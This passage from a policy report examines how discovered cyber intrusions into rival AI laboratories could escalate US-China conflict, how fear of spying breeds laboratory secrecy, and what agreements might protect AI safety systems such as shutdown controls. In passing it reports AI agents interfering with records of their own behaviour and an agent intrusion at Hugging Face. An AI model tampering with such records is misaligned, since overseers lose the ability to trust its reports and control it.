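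The reluctance has limits. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans supported retaliation in kind but would go further as the economic damage and deaths mounted. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports an experiment in which 2,025 American respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the attacker's identity was less certain, but were also less willing to give the benefit of the doubt to a rival than to an ally. If Americans heard of sabotage at a leading laboratory, they might therefore need less evidence to blame China than to blame a friendly country.

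All of these respondents were reacting to attacks that had already happened. A discovered foothold has usually done much less harm than those attacks, which should make people even less inclined to retaliate. But the cybersecurity dilemma depends on fear of what the intruder may do next, and the surveys did not measure that fear. Leaders also have secret intelligence and military advisers, so they may not react as the public does.

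War games put players closer to a leader's position. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes games in which military officers and university students worked in teams with limited resources. The researchers then turned the games into survey experiments about responding to an international crisis. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) draws on simulations and surveys to conclude that cyber operations do not push leaders toward military force and instead offer "a valuable escalatory offramp". A leader under pressure to act can hack the rival instead of bombing it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the US government, has called for more rigor in assessing such claims. The offramp argument also doesn't address how leaders react to finding a rival's tools in their own country's networks, since it concerns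 only how they choose to use cyber tools themselves.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger war game that came closer to that situation, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, once in a mild crisis and once in a more intense one. The researchers randomly assigned each team a way into the rival's nuclear command network, a weakness in its own, both, or neither.

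Players with vulnerable command networks showed no immediate urge to use their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them, although many scholars had predicted that states in this position would be tempted to. Teams that had a way into the rival's network behaved most riskily, because the access made them overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Teams that worried about their own vulnerability sometimes delegated the launch decision to junior commanders or automated systems, which made an accidental launch more likely.

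This result suggests that the intruder may be more dangerous than the frightened victim. A state with footholds in a rival's AI laboratories might become too confident that it could stop a training run at will, and threaten or attack the rival because of it. However, the players were dealing with nuclear command networks, where a mistake could mean immediate destruction. They might have been less cautious about a laboratory, where the first steps seem less dangerous.

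### Why cyber operations are poor tools of escalation

Borghard and Lonergan explain the lack of escalation by the technical limits of cyber operations. A government that wants to hit back harder may not be able to do so right away, because it needs access to the right target and tools made for it. Both can stop working when the defender updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said of its tools in 2019: "Our capabilities rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years."

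Even a cyberattack that is ready to launch may do less than the attacker hopes. The WannaCry malware of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers, but nearly all of them ran Windows 7, and the same version of the malware had no effect on machines with newer systems. An attacker who uses a cyber tool may also expose a secret method or lose a source of intelligence. The remaining option is military force, which Borghard and Lonergan think leaders will rarely choose because cyberattacks usually do too little damage to justify it.

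Their account also partly supports Buchanan. According to Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA whom they cite, Cyber Command's planners thought in 2009 and 2010 that the first 90 percent of the work was the same for reconnaissance, defense and attack. This work takes time, which slows escalation. Because the work is shared, a victim who finds an intruder partway through will also usually see activity that fits all three purposes.

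Two of the four limits would be weaker in a contest over AI. If both sides followed MAIM, each would already have footholds in the other's projects, so a victim of sabotage could retaliate in kind almost at once. Military force would also look less disproportionate to a government that believed the sabotage would make it lose the race. The other two limits would still apply. Engineers could often recover from sabotage by reloading a checkpoint, and a state that used its foothold would probably lose the ability to monitor its rival's progress.

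### Is cyber conflict an intelligence contest?

Some scholars think that governments stay calm about intrusions because they treat them as spying. In the roundtable *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, edited by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, Joshua Rovner describes rival agencies that try to steal information, protect their own and corrupt the other side's. An intelligence contest is about knowing more than the rival, and the winner tries to keep the rival uninformed, whereas war is about violence and winning it requires the loser to see who is stronger.

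Jon Lindsay similarly argues that new hacking groups have come to resemble old spy agencies because they face the same problems, much as dolphins have come to look like sharks. The editors add that if hacking is an extension of espionage, states may have settled the rules long ago by what they did and tolerated, and have less need to negotiate new ones. A government that finds a spy usually expels or prosecutes them and continues its own spying. The responses to the OPM and SolarWinds intrusions fit this pattern.

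Rovner's idea of an intelligence contest includes reading a rival's secrets, sabotaging its intelligence capabilities, and placing assets in advance in case of war. By this account, even a foothold intended for wartime could be a normal part of the competition. But he also suggests that attacks on critical infrastructure would bring new risks, which may be why states have so far mostly prepared such attacks without carrying them out. He considers how to compete "without triggering a military crisis" an open problem.

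Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject the comparison with espionage because they think hacking on the present scale differs in kind from traditional intelligence work. They argue that connected networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a state has to keep acting against its rivals, an approach they call persistent engagement. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018 as part of a more aggressive strategy. It expected that continuously opposing hackers, including in networks abroad, would make their operations harder and gradually teach both sides the limits of acceptable behavior.

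If the intelligence-contest view is right, both governments already know roughly how to treat a spy in an AI laboratory, although they have no custom for dealing with one who could also corrupt the model. Persistent engagement would let them develop such a custom through practice. But this would require more intrusions and lead to more discoveries, and learning a rival's limits this way would be dangerous at a laboratory close to a decisive model.

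Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, doubt that cyber operations always have the same effect. They argue that in fairly peaceful times hacking relieves pressure, because it gives leaders nonlethal options. They date this peaceful period from the end of the Cold War, so nearly all the evidence for restraint comes from it. They warn that the risk of escalation can change quickly when relations between states change.

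### How a discovery could be misread in a crisis

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) makes the most detailed case that a discovered intrusion could start a war. It considers a crisis between the United States and China, for instance over Taiwan, in which one side finds the other in an important network. The intruder would have entered long before the crisis, but the victim would be more likely to find the intruder during it, because governments search their networks harder when they expect an attack. Leaders would therefore tend to learn of intrusions when they had the least time to interpret them.

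Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish four ways in which the victim might respond.

| Response | How the victim sees the intrusion | Why it uses force or holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Inadvertent escalation** | A serious threat | It uses force because of the intrusion itself |
| **Deliberate escalation** | A serious threat that it could live with | It uses force because it also has political or military reasons to escalate |
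| **Restraint through low concern** | More bluster than danger | It holds back because it can absorb a cyberattack |
| **Restraint despite concern** | A serious threat | It holds back because war would cost too much or the stakes are too low |

Discovering an intrusion could lead to inadvertent escalation in several ways. Leaders might want to use a weapon before the intruder can disable it, or take the intrusion as proof that the rival is planning war. Surprise could also make them angry, and angry people tend to take more risks, whereas frightened people tend to be more cautious. The specialists who regard such intrusions as routine might not be present when senior officials decide how to respond.

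In the spring of 2026, a mistaken intelligence report nearly led the US military to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East, though the incident involved no network intrusion. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an assessment that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst had put intelligence about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material, and then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and stopped the operation.

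The story rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the error could have led to human extinction, but this assumes several further steps that nobody can test. The narrower lesson is well supported, that officials trusted a wrong finding more because it arrived in a familiar format and that a late check was enough to prevent the mistake. A summary that described a foothold as "preparation for attack" could mislead leaders in the same way, but checking it might take weeks.

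#### American confidence and Chinese silence

Buchanan and Cunningham looked for signs that each government understood the danger. In the United States, they found a secret 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden later leaked. It required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, including operations meant only to collect intelligence. In 2018, the Trump administration gave military commanders more freedom. By their account, American officials knew about the risk but had become confident they could manage it.

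Chinese military writers also knew that spying and attack are hard to tell apart. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's Academy of Military Science, calls the principles behind the two "essentially identical" and says an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. A 2015 book by military researchers explains that an effective cyberattack needs ample preparation. Xi Jinping warned in a 2016 speech that an intruder could stay hidden for years and that China did not know who had entered its networks or what they had done there.

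Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese military text that connected this problem to the danger of war in a crisis. *The Science of Military Strategy* says that every country conducts cyber reconnaissance and that the chance of it causing a crisis or war "is not high". Buchanan and Cunningham think Chinese planners had probably overlooked the risk, but the passage could also mean that the planners had considered it and judged it small, as many Western scholars do.

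Chinese scholars disagree about whether discovered intrusions lead to escalation. Liu Yangyue, of the National University of Defense Technology, used the same incident data as Western researchers and concluded that states do not inevitably assume the worst about a cyberattack. He worried more that a third party's intrusion, discovered by chance during a military operation, could set off a crisis. Lyu Jinghua, a former Chinese colonel, wrote with Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that one side might mistake intelligence gathering for an attack or preparation for one.

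Buchanan and Cunningham warn that their Chinese sources are older, scarcer and less authoritative than the American ones. China has also reorganized its military cyber forces since they wrote, most recently in 2024. Secret rules for handling a crisis would probably not appear in public texts, so their absence there is only weak evidence that no such rules exist.

In 2020 the United States and China had a general defense hotline but no crisis channel for cyber matters, while the United States and Russia had three such channels, including a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which might fill part of this gap if officials use it for suspected spying as well as accidents.

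Buchanan and Cunningham chose a Sino-American crisis as their case because it was the most likely to support the theory that discovered intrusions lead to escalation. The evidence did not clearly support it, and they do not claim to have shown that a discovered intrusion would start a war. The evidence did not rule out the danger either, because the two countries had not had a military crisis since they developed their cyber capabilities. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* likewise cautions that past restraint is limited evidence because nuclear-armed peers have not had such a crisis. China's restraint may also have had little to do with the nature of hacking. For years its armed forces were much weaker than America's, so it had good reason not to escalate any dispute, but that reason is fading as the military balance becomes more equal.

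### Would an AI laboratory be different?

The strongest reason to expect a different reaction is that a rival's AI project can create a motive for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The motive is the fear of domination, on which MAIM also rests, and it is stronger if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI would make domination possible, but later question this.

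They conclude that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and so would not serve even the likely winner. People who favor racing often see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Suppose the added danger of war takes 1.5 from whatever a state gains by racing. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither side raced. If its rival races, though, the state still does better by racing too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Each state would then want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and would have a strong reason to check by looking inside the other's laboratories.

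Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, "perhaps" with carefully designed deterrence. But Wildeford and Delaney warned about MAIM that a threat of sabotage can raise nuclear risk, because the victim might respond with much more than a cyberattack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes a more direct route, in which a nuclear power mistakes spying for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. An intrusion at an AI laboratory could be mistaken in this way if the laboratory's models or computers also supported the networks that control nuclear forces. Acton's argument would apply much less if they were separate.

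The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, which other states feared. Iran did not respond with military force, but it was much weaker than the United States. A Chinese or American government that found its most important AI project sabotaged would be far more able to retaliate, so Iran's restraint is only modest evidence that such a government would also hold back.

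Time pressure could weaken restraint on both sides. The side with a secret foothold may lose it at any time, and Schneider and colleagues cite a theory by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay that those with such a fleeting advantage are tempted to act before it disappears. The victim may fear that a few weeks of delay will decide the race. Peacetime espionage usually has no such deadline, and cyber operations are slow enough to give leaders time to think. They would lose much of that time if they believed the rival's training run was nearly finished.

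Unclear thresholds add to the danger of escalation. Governments have long experience with stolen documents, but they have not established whether copying a checkpoint, holding write access to a training cluster or slowing a run for a day counts as ordinary spying. A state could therefore cross a line that its rival had never announced. But a vague threshold can also help leaders who want to avoid a fight, because they can call a foothold espionage and respond to it as such.

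The effect of a private victim is less clear. A company might expel an intruder quietly, leaving governments nothing to escalate over. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the public about the 2023 break-in at its forum. A company might also publish its findings before officials had decided on a response, which would make a quiet settlement harder. FireEye, a private security company, found the SolarWinds intrusion and made it public, and the US government still took four months to announce a limited response. But FireEye was not competing with a Russian laboratory to finish a model, and no one in Washington thought those four months would decide which country dominated the other.

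## What does fear of intrusion do to AI laboratories?

Fear of intrusion leads AI laboratories to hide more of their work and gives governments a reason to help guard them. This secrecy and protection make theft harder but leave rivals with less evidence of what a laboratory is building. Fewer people can then notice a mistake or an abuse.

### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists call the process behind such measures securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in the late 1990s in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. An actor declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Success depends on whether people come to treat the danger as a threat to survival, not on how large it is.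 Later scholars added that securitization can also happen through routine, as officials extend vetting and surveillance without anyone announcing an emergency.

The best-known declaration about frontier laboratories is *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He thought AI that could do an AI researcher's job might plausibly arrive by 2027, and that China was getting the laboratories' most important secrets because their security was weak. He expected the US government to take charge of the work within a few years. That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project involved secret sites, vetted scientists and military command as well as money.

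The US government was slower to accept this view. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the administration at first gave AI companies a relatively free hand, then issued two more cautious directives in June 2026. Eleven senators wanted to go further. In January they urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, arguing that vetting could never be enough because Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). The government has not taken over the frontier laboratories, though Aschenbrenner expected it to.

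### What the laboratories have done

By June 2024, Google and OpenAI were screening staff and job applicants more strictly, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*. The companies feared that foreign governments would use employees to get at their intellectual property. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, encouraged some of the startups it backs to do the same.

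OpenAI went further in 2025. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", under which only employees formally admitted to a project may see its material or discuss it. The company also moved sensitive projects to isolated, offline systems. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI installed fingerprint locks and required approval for any connection to the outside internet. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

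The clampdown reportedly intensified after DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI accused it of distillation. Tents and fingerprint locks would not have prevented distillation, which requires only access to a released model. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach. Wilkins suggests that the company may also have been worried about Meta, which was hiring away its researchers.

How thorough the change was is unclear. In the autumn of 2026, people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. This is hard to reconcile with strict tenting, although some of these people may have been describing earlier years. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

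The companies have also taught their staff to be suspicious. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings. When prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over the hidden recording device, the director of the FBI called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The engineer's lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him with unlawful recording and had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

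Some specialists are working toward SL5, RAND's highest security level. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* mentions the SL5 Task Force's proposed standard, which calls for graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought that stronger security would require big changes to vetting, purchasing and buildings as well as computer systems, and expected these changes to be costly and difficult.

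### What governments have done

The first of the June 2026 directives, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ordered agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The results would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". Four days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI, which could include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting employees and improving data center security.

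On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further and required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

This closely fits the idea of an exceptional measure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before claimed that an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, was a controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had published three opinions saying that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power.

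But the order was not a response to spying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. The episode is therefore good evidence that the government treats frontier models as a security matter, but it tells us little about how fear of intrusion affects AI laboratories.

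Ordinary politics and law also limited the measure. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary said his department had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government could still send a similar letter about a future model.

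Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees throughout the industry from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. They left the idea out of the June 2 order after companies objected. Such a ban would have affected a large part of the workforce, since about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. China actively recruits these researchers, so a ban meant to keep secrets from China could push some people who know those secrets to move there.

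In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, four days into a board inquiry about reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a Chinese businesswoman to gather information about Nvidia and perhaps influence its position on selling chips to China. No public finding supports the allegation, and China rejects it. The board said it had no reason to believe that confidential information had been compromised. Nvidia gave no specific reason for Huang's departure, which also followed reports about his private life, so it is not clear that fear of espionage led to his resignation.

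Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 despite the affair. But Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed the affair's fallout among the new uncertainties in US-China relations, along with a possible revival of anti-Chinese feeling in Washington.

China has taken comparable precautions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Chinese authorities feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Many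 Chinese companies still release their models openly.

### How secrecy can feed the fear behind it

Fear of intrusion can set off a spiral between rival laboratories. A laboratory that discovers an intruder, or hears that another company has found one, closes off its projects, publishes less and becomes warier of people with foreign ties. A rival that had relied on papers, conferences and conversations then learns less, and may assume the worst about what it can no longer see. It may also intrude more deeply, for example by recruiting an employee or breaking into the training systems, where spying looks most like preparation for sabotage. If the laboratory discovers this, it will have better grounds for fear and will close off still more.

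Secrecy can make a rival more alarmed even when the laboratory's progress has not changed. Suppose a rival estimates that the laboratory is 18 months from a decisive model and is sure the estimate is right to within three months. The rival then sees no chance of the model arriving within a year. If the laboratory stops publishing, the rival's best guess may still be 18 months, but the range might widen to between 6 and 30 months. If every date in that range is equally likely, the chance of the model arriving within a year becomes 25 percent. In the earlier example based on Arnold's argument, the more fearful government would attack once it put the chance that its rival was about to win above 5 percent. If that government took "about to win" to mean that the model would arrive within a year, secrecy alone would have taken it past the 5 percent threshold.

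NSPM-11 contributes to both sides of the spiral. The section that offers American laboratories help against spies also directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies. This need not involve hacking, since many Chinese models are public. But Chinese officials can read the published order and know that a classified annex was due within 90 days, so they have good reason to protect their own laboratories more tightly.

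There is good evidence that companies and governments have become more secretive, but much less evidence that secrecy has made any state intrude more deeply. Intelligence agencies don't publish their reasons for intruding, and they wanted information about AI before the laboratories tightened their security. The later steps of the spiral are a reasonable inference from how frightened states behave, but nobody has documented a complete cycle.

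Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, warned that even rumors of fortified data centers could alarm a rival. A fortified site suggests that the owner expects an attack and means to continue anyway. It also takes a long time to build, so a rival that believed the rumor might want to strike before it was finished. Stronger passwords are less alarming because outsiders cannot see them and they don't protect against missiles.

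### A narrower circle of people who know

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention. It objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms the public cannot see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and test models, but under published law. The American threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly or favor some companies.

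Independent evaluators test whether models are safe and secure, and RUSI found that they will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Governments and laboratories have not agreed on how much access is enough. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR could correct the first account of the agents' motive because OpenAI let it read the agents' reasoning. A laboratory under stricter secrecy could refuse that kind of access on security grounds, and the public would have no way to tell whether the reason was genuine.

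Secrecy also makes it less likely that an insider will raise the alarm. Suppose each person who knows about a serious abuse has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If forty people know, the chance that at least one will report it is about 98.5 percent. If tenting reduces the group to five, the chance falls to 41 percent. The real difference could be larger, because people in a small group are easier to identify and may be more afraid to speak.

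This could concentrate power, because insiders may control systems that no outsider understands. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Militaries have good reason to want this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off their equipment during a war. But the rule also removes one check on misuse, the company's ability to refuse. The memorandum requires officials to respect civil liberties and holds commanders responsible for doing so, but outsiders will struggle to judge whether they comply if the relevant rules are classified.

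Individual companies may be poorly placed to resist government pressure. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each laboratory has to negotiate alone, and that giving the government early access can bring commercial advantages. Officials also depend on the companies. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting worried that too few people in government could interpret advances in AI, which left policymakers relying on what the companies chose to disclose. Under heavy secrecy, a few executives would therefore know what the most capable models could do, and a few officials would decide how to use them without being able to check what the executives told them.

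### Why laboratories should still protect themselves

Laboratories still have good reason to guard model weights, because criminals and smaller states might steal a model even if the United States and China trusted each other completely. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting were particularly concerned about thieves who could never train such a model themselves but could turn a stolen one into a weapon.

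By Jervis's test, a locked server is also as defensive as a fortress. The comparison is weaker for a rival that fears the model itself, because the model could later be used against that rival. Even so, a lock that only prevents copying limits such a rival much less than a bunker that would also keep the rival from stopping the project.

Good security may also reduce intrusion by making it a waste of effort. A state gains from trying to break in if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of what it would learn, exceeds the expected loss from trying and perhaps getting caught. Suppose the information is worth 100 and the expected loss is 10. With a 50 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 50 and the state tries. If better security cuts the chance to 5 percent, the expected gain falls to 5 and the state stays out. But if the new security also hides so much that the state becomes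 frightened and values the information at 400, the expected gain rises to 20 and it tries again. Security therefore works best when it makes theft difficult without making the project much more mysterious.

Some protections come closer to this than others.

| Protection | What it makes harder | What outsiders could still check |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights** | Copying the model | Almost everything, since evaluators can test the model where it is |
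| **Records of who used an internal model and what it produced** | Misuse by employees | What happened, if the laboratory shares the records |
| **Vetting matched to each person's access** | Recruiting the few people who could move the weights | Most things, if evaluators can pass the same checks |
| **Information tenting** | Leaks of ideas and methods | Only the projects that admit an evaluator |
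| **Bans based on nationality** | Some spying by employees | Little for foreign evaluators, even from allied countries |
| **Classified thresholds** | Learning what government testers look for | Not whether officials apply the rules fairly |

Just Security recommends the records and the graduated vetting, both adapted from methods that defense contractors already use. Most employees would need only a basic check, but the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would need a much more thorough one. Nationality alone would not usually decide the outcome, although American rules on weapons data might still keep Chinese citizens out of some work.

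The June restriction on Anthropic's models shows how a blunt measure can obstruct outside checking. Anthropic said the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release. Three days after the release, a British evaluator would have needed an American license to use it.

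## Could states agree to keep cyber operations away from AI facilities?

States could probably agree not to tamper with a short list of AI safety systems. A wider ban on intrusion would be much harder to enforce, and it would deprive both sides of information they want. Past agreements on hacking have had mixed results. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They have not publicly promised to keep cyber operations away from each other's laboratories.

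### Three possible rules

Under a complete ban, neither state would break into the other's AI laboratories or data centers for any reason. A no-tampering rule would let both sides keep spying but forbid them to change, damage or stop anything. A safety-systems rule would protect only a listed class of systems, such as the software that watches a model for dangerous behavior, the controls that shut it down and the barriers that keep it inside a test environment.

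| Rule | Could the victim detect a breach? | Would both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|
| **No intrusion at all** | Often not for months or years | Doubtful, since both would lose warning of the other's progress |
| **Spying allowed, no tampering** | Usually if a training run stops, but perhaps not if someone poisons a little data | The leader would gain more, because its rival would give up a way of slowing it down |
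| **No tampering with listed safety systems** | Fairly often, because the laboratory can test a few systems regularly | Yes, if both fear a model that nobody controls |

The more a state would gain by cheating, the more reliable detection has to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule is worth 10 units a year to each state, and that a state caught breaking it would lose five years of those benefits, or 50 units. If sabotaging the rival's best training run would bring 30 units, the chance of being caught must be above 60 percent to deter it. If disabling the rival's safety controls would bring only 5 units, a chance above 10 percent is enough.

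A complete ban would spare the victim from working out an intruder's purpose, because any foothold would be a breach. But a state could expect to break the ban for a long time without being caught. UNC6508, for example, stayed in medical networks for more than a year before Google found it. The state would also have a defensive reason to break the ban, since without spying it might learn too late that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The ban could also make discovering an intruder more dangerous. Governments can now treat a spy in a laboratory as a nuisance and respond quietly, but under a ban they would have to accuse the rival of a breach or let the agreement lapse.

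A no-tampering rule is closer to how governments already behave, since they tolerate a good deal of spying. Mazarr's proposal that states promise not to attack each other's AI projects would have much the same effect. But the two sides would not gain equally. In September 2026, Trump claimed that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). If Chinese leaders believed this, they would be giving up more than Washington by promising not to sabotage the other side's training runs. They might want something in return, such as access to chips. The rule would also forbid the sabotage that MAIM threatens, so a government that relied on MAIM could not sincerely accept it.

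The rule would leave footholds in place, and a victim who found one would still have to guess its purpose. States could reduce this problem by agreeing to limit their spies to read-only access. In the earlier crisis example, 60 percent of the footholds used for spying had write access. If the agreement cut that share to 10 percent, a victim would put the chance of attack at 7 percent instead of 14 after finding read-only access, and at 86 percent instead of 50 after finding write access. The type of access would then be better evidence of intent, but a spy who carelessly took write access would be much more likely to be mistaken for a saboteur. Read-only access would also be less reassuring if saboteurs began with it too.

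The rule against attacking safety systems is the easiest to justify. A state that disabled the controls on a rival's most capable model could release a model that attacked its own networks too. Violations are also easier to detect than tampering with training data. A laboratory knows how its shutdown controls should behave and can test them every day, but it cannot know how a model would have turned out if trained on clean data.

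A state might still be tempted to trigger a rival laboratory's emergency shutdown, which may be the quickest way to stop a training run. The rule would therefore have to forbid using safety controls as well as disabling them. A laboratory might also label its whole computing cluster a safety system to protect it from sabotage. And AI agents sometimes interfere with records of their own behavior, as METR found at OpenAI, so a laboratory that discovered an altered control might blame a foreign government for something its own model had done.

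The list would also need careful drafting, because detailed system descriptions would help an attacker. It could name functions, such as shutdown controls, without identifying the machines that perform them. Governments are more used to considering such limits for nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* mentions proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over consequential cyberattacks.

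### What earlier rules achieved

The broadest existing rules come from the United Nations. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in ways that break international law. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that December.

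In the same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer also accused them of this attack. If the charges are true, Russia broke the norm within months of helping to write it.

The norm would be even less useful against pre-positioning. Volt Typhoon's footholds in American utilities have caused no known damage, so China could keep them without clearly breaching a rule about damage. States can also decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure. Britain added data centers to its list in 2024, but if a state designated its laboratories as critical, its rivals would not have to treat them that way.

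Another of the 2015 norms is a better model for a rule protecting safety systems. Under it, states should not harm the computers of another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with serious hacking incidents, and should not use their own teams to attack anyone. The ban on attacks gives rivals some reason to leave the teams alone. An equivalent rule for AI could require laboratories to run only safety functions on the protected systems.

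A later group of experts failed to agree in 2017, but UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. It gives every member a place to discuss the norms and propose new ones. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so it cannot establish who broke a norm if the accused state objects.

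#### The Obama–Xi accord

The best evidence that a narrow rule can change behavior comes from an agreement between the United States and China. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover other spying. The leaders of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the largest economies, endorsed the same principle two months later.

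In June 2016 the cybersecurity company FireEye reported that the number of break-ins it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The accord cannot explain all of this fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Its figures covered only the intrusions it could see, and some groups may have become better at hiding.

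The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was violating the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing secrets for China's Ministry of State Security from companies in at least a dozen countries. By then the two governments were in a trade war, so each had less to lose if the agreement collapsed.

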